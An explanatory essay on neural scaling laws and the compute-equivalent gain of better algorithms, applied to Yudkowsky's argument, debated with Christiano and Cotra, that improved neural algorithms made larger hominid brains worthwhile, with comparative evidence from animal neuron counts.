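# Neural algorithms and returns to scale: can an architecture make additional neurons pay off more?

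## What it means for a network to scale well

A neural network is a collection of simple connected units, or neurons, that turns inputs into outputs and improves by adjusting its connections. Brains are networks of living cells, and artificial neural networks are computer programs loosely modelled on them. Larger brains use more energy, and larger artificial networks need more chips, electricity and training data. Returns to scale are the improvement in performance that these extra resources bring.

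In a 2021 exchange, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that natural selection began to favor larger brains only after evolution had found better neural algorithms, which he compared to ReLUs and Transformers, two inventions from machine learning. His argument implies that returns to scale depend on a network's algorithm, so that a better algorithm makes each added neuron more useful. The algorithm here means everything about a network except its size, data and hardware, including which neurons connect to which, what each part computes and how the network learns. Testing this claim requires a measure of how much a network gains from scale, and research on artificial networks has produced one.

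### Neurons, parameters, compute and loss

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function called the activation function. The multipliers are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each typically takes input from every neuron in the layer before it, so the number of parameters grows faster than the number of neurons as layers widen. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts roughly 12·n·d² parameters in a Transformer with n layers of width d, so doubling the width of every layer quadruples the parameter count.

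A network's architecture is the pattern of connections between its units, together with what each part computes. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is an activation function that passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Adopting it changes what each neuron does with its sum, but not how the neurons are connected. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is an architecture that reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. If information from an early word matters later, it has to be kept in that memory through all the steps in between. In the Transformer architecture, each position in a sequence can draw directly on every earlier position through an operation called attention. Early words stay available without passing through a fixed-size memory, but the computation grows as the text gets longer.

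Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the network. Training a network of N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6·N·D operations. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that is about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

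Training data usually grow with the network. If they grow in proportion to the parameters, as in current recipes for compute-optimal training, doubling the width quadruples both the parameters and the data, and compute goes up sixteenfold. The return per extra neuron therefore differs from the return per extra operation, even though both describe the same curve.

Researchers mostly judge a network's performance by its loss, a measure of prediction error that training reduces. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% on the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 13.5%.

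### The scaling law

When researchers train a series of networks of one design at larger and larger budgets and plot the loss against compute, the points tend to fall on a smooth curve. A formula for such a curve is a scaling law:

L = L0 + a·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. L0 is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however large the network is, because the data are partly unpredictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats L0 as a property of the data that is the same for every architecture, and sets it at 1.9 for the web text used in the paper. Other researchers' fits on similar text range from about 1.7 to 2.0. The remainder, a·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can reduce.

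The exponent α sets how steeply the reducible loss falls. Economists would call it an elasticity, because 1% more compute removes about α percent of the reducible loss. The coefficient a multiplies the reducible loss, so changing a moves the curve up or down without changing α.

Measured exponents for language models are around 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the data and the form of the fit, and exponents this small mean slow progress. At α = 0.10, doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.10), or 0.933, a cut of about 7%. Halving the reducible loss takes ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand. The gains are larger per doubling of network size. If data grow in proportion to parameters, doubling the parameters quadruples compute and cuts the reducible loss by 13%, while doubling the width cuts it by 24%. These figures are equally correct, but comparisons of "returns per neuron"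 in brains with "returns per operation" in machines need to keep them separate.

A scaling law of this kind describes the best result available at each compute budget when the budget is divided well between parameters and data. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture as a family of models indexed by compute. Determining whether one architecture scales better than another therefore requires comparing the two families across the whole range of compute, because comparing one network from each cannot settle the question, however carefully the two are matched.

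### Three ways to improve the curve

A better algorithm can lower the coefficient a. If a falls by 10%, the reducible loss is 10% lower at every budget. When the loss minus L0 is plotted on logarithmic axes, the scaling law is a straight line, and lowering a shifts the line down without changing its slope.

A new algorithm can also raise the exponent. This makes the line steeper, so the advantage over the old algorithm widens as compute grows. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) single out the exponents as very important to anyone deciding whether to scale up an existing model, because they govern how quickly performance improves with more data and larger networks.

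Comparing coefficients is straightforward only when the exponents are equal. In the formula above, a is the reducible loss the curve would give at a budget of one operation, which is far below any real network's budget. A steeper line often starts higher when extended back to that point. In the fits of Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer has a larger coefficient and a larger exponent than the LSTM, but its loss is lower throughout the fitted range. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring compute relative to a realistic base budget, so their coefficient is the reducible loss at that budget.

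The third kind of improvement is a later plateau. Every loss curve flattens as it nears L0, but the curves of some architectures may flatten sooner because those architectures cannot represent some pattern in the data at any size. Their loss then settles above L0, and the gap is due to the architecture rather than the data. An architecture without that limitation keeps improving after the limited one has stopped, even if both curves had the same coefficient and exponent while they were falling.

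A milder version of this appears in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which compares two toy models where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. In the first, capability equals A·T, so doubling the quality of the algorithms raises capability as much as doubling compute, at any scale. In the second, capability equals min(A, T)·T, so it grows with the square of compute until T reaches A, and only in proportion to compute afterwards. Better algorithms raise the level of compute at which growth slows, but they don't help a developer whose compute is still below A. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an extreme case, but it is the simplest illustration of how the benefits of better software and greater scale might depend on each other.

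Researchers disagree about which of these changes an architecture can make. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that for today's language models, architecture changes the coefficients but not the exponents. Chen and colleagues, however, report architectural changes that raised the exponent.

### The compute-equivalent gain

A loss difference of 0.05 is hard for most people to interpret, and its significance changes along the curve. The amount of compute the better algorithm saves is easier to understand. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain, f(C), so that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of the old algorithm with compute C. If f is 3, the new algorithm needs a third of the compute. Earlier work mostly treated this gain as a single number, but writing it as a function of C allows it to change as compute budgets grow.

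The formula for f follows from the scaling law. Let a and α belong to the old algorithm, and a′ and α′ to the new one. Matching performance means equal loss, and since both algorithms face the same data, L0 cancels:

a·C^(−α) = a′·(C/f)^(−α′)

Rearranging to put the new algorithm's compute on one side gives

(C/f)^(α′) = (a′/a)·C^α

Taking the power 1/α′ of both sides gives

C/f = (a′/a)^(1/α′)·C^(α/α′)

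and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′)·C^(1−α/α′)

Only the last factor contains C. If the old and new exponents are equal, C is raised to the power zero, so the factor equals 1 and f is the same at every budget. Such an improvement is scale-invariant. If the new exponent is larger, the power is positive and f grows with compute. If it is smaller, f shrinks as compute grows, and an algorithm that looks excellent in small tests may end up worse than the one it replaced. In both of these cases, the improvement is scale-dependent.

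As a hypothetical example, if both exponents are 0.10 and the new coefficient is 10% lower, then f = (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9, at every scale. The saving is this large because the curve is so flat that moving down it by 10% takes a lot of compute. With a flatter curve, where both exponents are 0.05, the same 10% reduction would give a saving of about 8 times. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore be a sign that added scale helps little, as much as a sign that the new algorithm is very good.

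In the second case, the exponent rises from 0.08 to 0.10. The power on C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies f by 1000^0.2, or about 4. In the table, the two algorithms in this case are assumed to perform equally at 10^15 operations.

| Compute of the old algorithm | f with a 10% lower coefficient | f with the exponent raised from 0.08 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2.9 | 1 |
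| 10^18 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 10^21 | 2.9 | 16 |
| 10^24 | 2.9 | 63 |

A researcher testing both at 10^15 operations would keep the first and discard the second. At 10^12 operations, the second would look harmful, with f at about a quarter. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt small networks and help large ones, in which case nobody working at small scale would have reason to pursue them.

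Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that this distinction affects how much testing an improvement needs. One test at one scale is enough to measure a scale-invariant gain, but for a scale-dependent one, researchers have to test at many scales and then extrapolate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which a gain of 2 at 10^15 operations becomes a gain of 1,000 at 10^25. By the formula above, the old exponent would have to be about 73% as large as the new one. Careful measurements can detect much smaller differences. One of the architectures that Chen and colleagues trained had a gain of 1.30 at 10^18 operations and 1.55 at 10^20, which corresponds to an exponent only about 4% larger than the standard Transformer's.

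The formula fails when the old algorithm's loss plateaus, but the definition still applies. Suppose the old algorithm has nearly stopped improving. The new one matches its final loss with a finite amount of compute, and any further compute spent on the old algorithm is wasted, so f grows in direct proportion to C. Gundlach and colleagues leave f undefined for losses below the old algorithm's plateau, because no amount of compute would let it reach them.

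### When an added neuron "pays off more"

The claim that a better algorithm increases the returns to scale can't quite be checked directly against the curves, because the answer depends on how one measures those returns.

Whether a new algorithm benefits less, equally or more from scale than an old one can depend on how the benefit is measured. In the first case, the exponents are equal and the new algorithm's coefficient is 10% lower, so at a budget where the old algorithm has a reducible loss of 1.00, the new one has 0.90. Doubling the compute lowers the old algorithm's loss to 0.933, a gain of 0.067, and the new one's to 0.840, a gain of 0.060. The new algorithm gains less in absolute loss because it has less error left to remove. In proportion to the remaining error, both gain the same 7%. In effective compute, meaning the compute the old algorithm would need to reach the same loss, each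 operation under the new algorithm counts for 2.9 of the old ones.

A larger exponent resolves some of this, but not all. If the exponent rises from 0.08 to 0.10, each doubling of real compute multiplies effective compute by 2^1.25, or about 2.4, whereas a scale-invariant improvement would only double it. Each doubling also removes a larger share of the remaining error above the floor. The absolute gain per doubling still eventually drops below the old algorithm's, because the new algorithm has much less error left to remove. If the two start with the same error, this happens at about 50,000 times the starting budget, where the old algorithm would need about 15 times as much compute to match the new one.

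The choice of measure affects whether a bigger network is worth building. A buyer who pays a fixed price per operation and values every 0.01 reduction in loss equally should keep adding compute until the next operation costs more than the error it removes is worth. With α = 0.10, a scale-invariant improvement that lowers the coefficient by 10% makes the best purchase about 9% smaller, because the better algorithm reaches a good result with less compute and each further operation removes less error. The same reasoning would favour a slightly smaller brain in an animal facing this trade-off.

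Most buyers, and probably most animals, want results such as completed tasks or food rather than low loss itself, and those results may depend on loss very unevenly. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes the puzzle this creates for AI. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues published, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, which would count as failure in most fields. But financial returns may rise so fast with quality that the investment is still a good one. If they rise fast enough, the marginal return increases with scale even though each addition of compute reduces the loss by less.

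Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose a task consists of many steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and mistakes are never corrected. The longest task that succeeds at least half the time then has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 80% to 90% lengthens it from about 3 steps to between 6 and 7. Raising p from 99% to 99.5%, a twentieth as large an improvement, lengthens it from 69 steps to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that the length of task a model completes can grow rapidly even as its scores on short tests level off. Real models sometimes notice and fix their errors, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, the later, smaller gains in accuracy are the valuable ones when measured by task length, which changes the buyer's calculation.

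Another common measure is the number of points that each doubling of compute adds to a capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a single capability score to a straight line against the logarithm of compute. A better algorithm can raise the line, so that each doubling adds as many points as before, or make it steeper, so that each doubling adds more. Only a steeper line is an increase in returns by this measure. The two cases match scale-invariant and scale-dependent improvements because the score is linear in the logarithm of compute.

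The compute-equivalent gain compares how much compute two algorithms need to reach the same loss on the same data, so it does not depend on how valuable a reduction in loss is. Experiments can therefore show whether f grows with scale without any theory of value. Judging whether a larger network is worth the extra resources does require such a theory, and for brains that means knowing how much an animal benefits from a small reduction in error.

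## The argument: better neural algorithms made larger brains worth having

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which leaves less for muscle, immune defence and offspring. Natural selection enlarges a brain only while the extra neurons add more to fitness (the number of descendants an animal leaves) than the same energy would add elsewhere in the body. Yudkowsky tries to explain why this condition held for human ancestors but not for so many other animals.

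Yudkowsky made the argument in September 2021, in a written debate with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They were debating how abruptly AI would improve. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress from bigger budgets and many small refinements, while Yudkowsky thought a few new ideas could matter a great deal. Cotra asked how far his view of AI rested on his view of human evolution. As she understood it, he believed that a small change in the brain's software had raised the returns to a bigger brain.

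### The argument in steps

In this debate, hominids are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, and general intelligence is the ability to learn and reason about many unrelated kinds of problem. Yudkowsky's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Extra neurons cost energy, in proportion to their number.
2. Large animals can bear this cost more easily, because a given amount of brain tissue takes a smaller share of their energy. An elephant's brain already weighs three to four times as much as a human's, and elephants would not face the deaths in childbirth that large heads cause in humans.
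3. More intelligence would have helped at least some large species. The human environment does not look special enough to be unique over geological time. The part of the human way of life that rewards intelligence is itself a product of intelligence, so it can't explain how the growth started.
4. If extra neurons brought steady gains under any algorithm, large dinosaurs should have evolved big brains and high intelligence long before hominids did.
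5. Dinosaurs did not, and elephants have not become generally intelligent either. Their algorithms must therefore have returned little on extra neurons.
6. Better algorithms evolved in the lineage that led to hominids. Brains first had to acquire "the equivalents of ReLUs and Transformers", and much else besides, because no animal could afford enough hardware to do without them.
7. After that, extra neurons were worth their cost, and selection enlarged hominid brains long before intelligence paid off in guns or rockets.

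Fossils don't directly record how well dinosaurs' neural algorithms would have scaled, so the argument relies on their small brains as evidence. Yudkowsky said one could draw curves for the benefits and drawbacks of brain size, fit them to hominids, and show that dinosaurs should have evolved large brains first. Cotra asked whether anyone had done the calculation, and he could not cite one.

### The 2013 version

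Eight years earlier, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a long paper on how quickly an AI could improve itself, had drawn a similar conclusion from the growth of hominid brains, without using dinosaurs. Its reasoning comes from economics. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about the same fitness whichever organ receives it. If the immune system gave a better return than the brain, selection would move energy from the brain to the immune system until the returns were equal.

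The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that allows the same thinking on 19%. If the animal has little use for more thinking, or if extra neurons add little to its thinking, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Similarly, someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient.

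Hominid brains instead grew and used more energy. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it because each unit now accomplishes more. Yudkowsky inferred that as hominid neural algorithms improved, each increase in brain size added more fitness than before, so the optimal size increased.

In *New report*, the April 2013 announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky took the growth of hominid brains as evidence that the marginal fitness returns on brain size had risen, "presumably due to improved brain wiring algorithms". He did not consider it direct evidence of how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

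Yudkowsky's 2013 paper concluded that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic", based on how long human evolution took. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to produce a human, Yudkowsky reasoned, evolution would probably have taken much less than five million years. This argument depends on selection for intelligence having been strong throughout, which Cotra later questioned.

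The paper also concedes that a fourfold increase in brain size gives almost no quantitative information about the returns to a larger brain with the algorithm held fixed. Difficult births may have limited head size. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that selection for size had weakened by then. And a larger brain raises fitness by improving thinking, which in turn leads to more descendants, so skull size reflects both steps together.

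Hardware and software also make each other more valuable. In Yudkowsky's analogy, an innovation that costs $1 million and improves all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million but an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. A mutation that improves wiring is likewise worth more in a larger brain, and a more valuable mutation spreads faster and is less likely to disappear by chance. Brain growth and rewiring may therefore have sped each other up, which makes it hard to credit either one with the result.

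### A toy model of brain size

A small model, offered only as an illustration, makes it easier to see what brain growth can and cannot show. Let n be the number of neurons, and let the brain's cognitive output be k·n^s. The factor k is the quality of the software, and s is a number between 0 and 1, so each added neuron contributes less than the one before. Let V be the fitness value of a unit of cognitive output, and c the fitness cost of a neuron. The net benefit of the brain is then

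V·k·n^s − c·n

Selection should enlarge the brain until one more neuron adds exactly as much as it costs:

s·V·k·n^(s−1) = c

Solving for n gives the best brain size:

n = (sVk/c)^(1/(1−s))

At s = 0.5 the outer power is 2, so doubling the quality of the software quadruples the best number of neurons. But so does doubling the value of intelligence to the animal or halving the burden each neuron places on it.

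| Change, with s = 0.5 | Best number of neurons | Total cost of the brain | Cognitive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software quality k doubles | 4× | 4× | 4× |
| Cost per neuron c halves | 4× | 2× | 2× |
| Value of cognition V doubles | 4× | 4× | 2× |

An observer who knows only that the brain quadrupled cannot tell which change took place. Knowing the total resources the brain uses would help to identify a change to neurons that each need fewer resources, because in that case the total only doubles. It would not distinguish better software from an environment that rewards intelligence more. To do that, the observer would need to know how well the animal thinks, and even then the answer would depend on how closely the model fits real brains.

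The exponent s is the same in every row. Doubling k doubles every brain's output, which at s = 0.5 is equivalent to giving it four times as many neurons. This corresponds to a scale-invariant improvement in a neural network, and it still makes a larger brain worth having. Yudkowsky's claim that better algorithms raised the marginal return on neurons could therefore be true even if no algorithm changed the exponent.

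Raising the exponent s increases the best brain size by a larger factor in animals that already have larger brains. Suppose s rises from 0.5 to 0.6, with n counted in units of some small reference brain. For an animal with V·k/c equal to 20, the best size rises from 100 to about 500, or fivefold. For one with V·k/c equal to 200, it rises from 10,000 to about 158,000, or nearly sixteenfold. Doubling k instead, with s still at 0.5, would have quadrupled both. In principle, biologists could look for this difference among species that inherited the same improvement, but they would have to rule out changes in diet, body size and way of life that also affect V and c.

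The model also assumes that fitness rises in proportion to cognitive output. If fitness rose only with the logarithm of output, doubling k would leave the best brain size unchanged. If an animal needed only a fixed amount of thinking, doubling k would let it manage with a quarter of the neurons. The buyer of compute in the previous section, who bought slightly less after an improvement, was in a similar position. So better algorithms make larger brains worthwhile only for animals that would still benefit enough from more thinking.

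### Other explanations for small-brained dinosaurs

In the model, brain size depends on V, k and c only through V·k/c. Suppose each neuron reduced a large dinosaur's fitness by a tenth as much as it reduced an early hominid's. If their software (k) and their use for intelligence (V) were equal, the dinosaur's optimal brain size would have been a hundred times the hominid's at s = 0.5. Real dinosaurs' small brains would then mean that V·k was much lower for them. Yudkowsky attributes this to k, but a lower V would fit the fossils equally well.

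Cotra first responded that intelligence may have brought most animals only modest benefits. If selection for it was weak to moderate, enlarging a brain might take a few million years, and the speed of human evolution would no longer be evidence of a change in software. Yudkowsky replied with the third step of his argument, that the human niche was not special enough to explain what happened. The dispute depends largely on how much intelligence benefited dinosaurs, which neither of them had estimated.

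Christiano suggested that other lineages had too little time to evolve high intelligence. He thought that elephants would probably produce a much smarter descendant within tens of millions of years, or perhaps a hundred million, and dinosaurs within hundreds of millions. By his account, the fastest lineage became intelligent first and prevented the others from doing so, with primates beating birds "by a hair". Non-avian dinosaurs lasted roughly 165 million years, so if these guesses are right, they may have died out too soon. The absence of intelligent dinosaurs could therefore mean either slow or negligible returns on brain size.

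Elephants were harder for Christiano to explain. He said that their brains are large mostly because they operate large bodies, and that elephants have few synapses, the connections between neurons, compared with humans. Yudkowsky replied that adding synapses would require little extra from an elephant, since it already has a large head and energy budget. Christiano accepted that the theory that size matters most takes "a modest predictive hit" from big animals not being much smarter.

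He also rejected the assumption that evolution will find whatever an animal's metabolism allows. Birds get more intelligence from less energy than primates do, using smaller synapses that need less energy. Primates could presumably benefit from such synapses, but they have not evolved them. Yudkowsky answered that if low-energy synapses were enough, some animal should have scaled them up long ago and taken over the world. Each man thought the example showed that the other's position was absurd.

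Yudkowsky suggested that because birds are tiny, they had more to gain from efficient hardware and software than from added neurons, though he called this an after-the-fact "handwave". In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Carl Shulman, another participant, argued from neuron counts that birds and primates may owe some of their advantage to better hardware, which would mean a lower c in the toy model.

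### Before or after the split from chimpanzees

Even if better algorithms made larger brains worthwhile, those algorithms could have evolved at any time between the dinosaurs and modern humans. Christiano thought the important change came early. He said brain size had grown at an accelerating rate in both birds and primates, so whatever allowed brains to scale was in place well before humans and chimpanzees separated. Chimpanzees are also remarkably intelligent compared with most animals, and it would be an odd coincidence if one exceptional development had produced them and an unrelated one had then produced humans.

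Yudkowsky argued that some of the same facts supported his own view. If size were the main cause of intelligence, he said, brains should have grown fastest in the largest animals, or in those whose successful members ate the most. Instead, they grew fastest in animals that were already clever, as one would expect if algorithms mattered most. Christiano agreed that the pattern fitted a world in which birds and chimpanzees have good algorithms, and by this point the two disagreed little about the dinosaurs.

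Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for an algorithmic innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, which need not have occurred between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not require an innovation in that later period in the same way. He was most confident that hominids started out with more scalable algorithms than dinosaurs had. He also believed strongly, though less so, that these initial algorithms did not scale very well by themselves, so many gene variants affecting brain circuitry must have spread while hominid brains were growing.

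As evidence for the later changes, he cited the prefrontal cortex, which he said had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain, and signs of recent genetic adaptation. He was not sure that the adaptation involved the brain, or that any brain changes had affected reasoning rather than motivation. Dating the mutations in brain-related genes would be a more direct test, and he said he would look harder for such a study if it could change people's minds.

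He also guessed that about 95% of what separated hominids from dinosaurs was already present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. This is compatible with his 2013 view that most differences between humans and chimpanzees are algorithmic, because algorithmic changes after that ancestor could be a small part of the difference from dinosaurs and still be most of the difference from chimpanzees. But the guess does place more of the change before that ancestor, as Christiano does.

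Christiano argued, partly from variation among living people, that brain size and modest adaptations for culture could account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average. He extrapolated this trend down to a chimpanzee-sized brain and got a score about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40, which he thought was roughly right for chimpanzees.

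Yudkowsky called the comparison "pretty blatantly false". He said that people with an IQ of 40 often have damaged brains, and a damaged human brain is not a scaled-down one. The comparison also requires a very long extrapolation. The 2013 paper gives a correlation of around 0.3 between brain size and IQ. At that rate, an IQ four standard deviations below average corresponds to a brain about 13 standard deviations smaller than average, which no healthy human population contains. The correlation may not be wholly causal either, because good childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could raise both brain size and IQ, as Yudkowsky notes.

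Christiano said he might be counting as "size" some algorithmic improvements that usually accompany it and resemble earlier improvements in primates. Larger brains need structural changes to work well, and he saw a parallel in language models. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two generations of its Transformer-based models, OpenAI adjusted the normalization, which keeps signals at a manageable size as they pass through the layers. He said that adding layers without such fixes eventually stops working.

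Christiano put the difference between an LSTM and a Transformer at only about threefold. He would even accept that a difference like this separated humans from ancestors with brains a third the size, provided there had been about ten similar differences earlier. Yudkowsky asked about 27 such differences, with 243 further back. Christiano first said "sure", then decided that 27 was not plausible. By then they agreed that some changes had occurred but disagreed about how many there were and how large.

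### Yudkowsky's test and the place of AI

Yudkowsky proposed that AI could provide evidence. If GPT-style systems stopped improving and needed an architectural innovation to get much further, he said, that would support the view that humans differ qualitatively from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If developers could keep making progress by enlarging the same design, which he called "Stack More Layers", that would support the view that size matters most. He thought even one innovation could be significant, because a single change can have a large effect and natural selection cannot make many of them.

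Christiano thought "any" innovation was too low a bar, since the changes in normalization had arguably met it already. Yudkowsky did not count those as architectural innovations, though he did count the Transformer. He refused to say which future changes would qualify because he did not want to help anyone find them. Without a list agreed in advance, each of them could interpret the same later model as support for his own view.

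A few days later, Yudkowsky explained that he saw techniques as saturating, after which further training helps only if developers find new ones. In the previous section's terms, each new technique plateaus later than the last. Christiano agreed that a design developed at one scale usually fails at much larger scales, but he expected ordinary engineering to fix the problems. The test therefore depends on the compute-equivalent gain from each change and on whether that gain grows with scale, not on the number of changes.

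Cotra summarised Christiano's view as one in which the major innovations come early, at a low level of intelligence, as they did in small birds and primates, and a long period of enlargement and routine adjustment follows. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, she asked why the innovation that made AI scalable could not already have happened. It might have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the method that calculates how each parameter should change to reduce a network's error. If it was something like the Transformer, she said, forecasts based on past progress in software already allow for more innovations of that kind.

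A commenter on the transcript thought Cotra had read Yudkowsky as conceding more than he did. In the commenter's interpretation, Yudkowsky holds that primates evolved algorithms that scaled better, but not well enough, so further innovations should have appeared during hominid evolution. At least one of these would have supplied the general ability first used to make handaxes and later to build spaceships.

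Yudkowsky's remarks in the following weeks also suggest this. He expected general AI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Asked whether the Transformer was a big insight, he said it was hard to judge. He was more confident about an earlier advance, learning to train deep networks without their signals exploding or dying out. In November 2021 he described general intelligence as something that starts working once enough pieces come together. If he is right, a brain or an AI system could have several of the necessary pieces and still benefit little from extra size until it gained the last one. In the toy model, by contrast, every improvement in k immediately makes a larger brain worthwhile.

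## Evidence from comparing animal brains

The argument that better neural algorithms made larger brains worth the extra resources relies on comparisons between species. To check it, biologists would need to know how many neurons each animal has, what resources those neurons use, and how well the animal thinks. They have good figures only for the number of neurons, and most of those date from after 2005, when a faster way of counting appeared.

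### How researchers count neurons

Older counts came from stereology, in which researchers count the cells in small samples of sliced tissue and scale up to the whole brain. Neurons are much denser in some places than in others, so too few samples can give a badly wrong total. A newer method, the isotropic fractionator, avoids this problem by destroying the tissue's structure. Researchers grind a preserved piece of brain in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact, stain the DNA, and shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly. They count the nuclei in a few small samples and scale up to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells, and an antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons shows what fraction are neurons.

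The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed the method with Roberto Lent. According to her 2011 paper, *Not All Brains Are Made the Same*, it takes about a day per brain structure, and repeated counts typically vary by less than 10%. A few types of neuron lack the marker that the antibody recognises, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect the totals.

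The two methods sometimes disagree widely. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) cut half of one whale's brain into blocks, 148 of them from the cerebral cortex, and counted the neurons in every block. Doubling the cortical count gave 3.2 billion neurons, whereas an earlier stereological study had found 12.8 billion. The researchers suspect that the older studies took too few samples. One of those studies gave the pilot whale more than 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice the human number. If that figure were right, the number of cortical neurons would be a poor guide to intelligence.

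Even the human neuron count is uncertain. The usual figure is 86 billion, but *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts the plausible range at 61 to 99 billion. The fourfold disagreement over the minke whale is larger than many of the differences between species that researchers want to explain, so the comparisons below mostly use counts made with the same method.

### What ten times the neurons weighs

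Within a group of related animals, brain mass tends to follow a power law in the number of neurons. The early counts that Carl Shulman cited in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* gave an exponent of about 1.6 for rodents and 1.1 for primates. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons would therefore weigh about 40 times as much (10^1.6), and a primate brain about 13 times as much (10^1.1). Unlike the exponents in scaling laws for AI models, these exponents don't measure how performance changes with scale.

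Later counts have changed the figures a little. Herculano-Houzel's 2011 fit for rodents and rabbits has an exponent of 1.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 to 1.75, so ten times the neurons could require 18 to 56 times the mass. The interval for primates is much narrower and implies 11 to 16 times the mass. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used fits that cover many more kinds of mammal.

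| Animals and part of the brain | Exponent | Mass for ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rodents and rabbits, whole brain | 1.50 | 32× |
| All non-primates, whole brain | 1.29 | 20× |
| Primates, whole brain | 1.13 | 13× |
| All non-primates, cortex | 1.58 | 38× |
| Primates, cortex | 1.09 | 12× |

The contrast between 40 and 13 is therefore more accurate for the cortex than for the whole brain. The difference is already visible in animals of modest size. The agouti, a large rodent, has 795 million neurons in a 17.7-gram cortex, while the owl monkey has 1.5 billion in a 15.7-gram cortex.

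The gap widens as brains grow, and popular accounts often extend it to human scale. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* estimates that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms, while Herculano-Houzel's 2011 curve gives about 20 kilograms. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the largest rodent brain in the data, the capybara's, weighs under 100 grams, but both are far above the human brain's 1.4 kilograms.

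The difference comes from the size of the neurons. In most mammals, the average neuron in the cortex gets larger as the number of neurons rises, but in primates it barely grows. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 species and found that every group except primates shared the same scaling rule for the cortex. They infer that early mammals followed this rule and that the primate line departed from it. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, place the change in the ancestors of monkeys and apes. Either way, the change happened tens of millions of years before humans and chimpanzees separated.

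### Shulman's hardware reply

Shulman used these counts to argue that any innovation behind the growth of bird and primate brains may have been in hardware rather than software. Smaller neurons let an animal fit more of them into a skull it can carry. They also shorten the distances signals have to travel, so a primate or bird could think faster than an elephant or whale with the same number of neurons. Thicker nerve fibres would speed up the larger brain, but according to Scientific American, doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40% faster.

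It is less clear whether dense packing also saves energy. Kverková and colleagues treat the brain's energy use as proportional to its number of neurons, whatever their size. In that case, a primate's neuron uses about as much energy as a rodent's, and the primate saves weight, space and time rather than energy. There is stronger evidence that neurons use less energy in birds. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, measured glucose use in the brains of awake pigeons and found that each neuron needed about a third as much as a typical mammal's.

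Neuron counts can't rule out a change in the brain's algorithms, because the counting method dissolves the connections between neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas point out that neuron density indicates the average volume of a neuron, including its branches, but not which branches have grown or shrunk. If neurons stay small as the brain expands, they may be making fewer long connections, which would count as a change of architecture in an artificial network.

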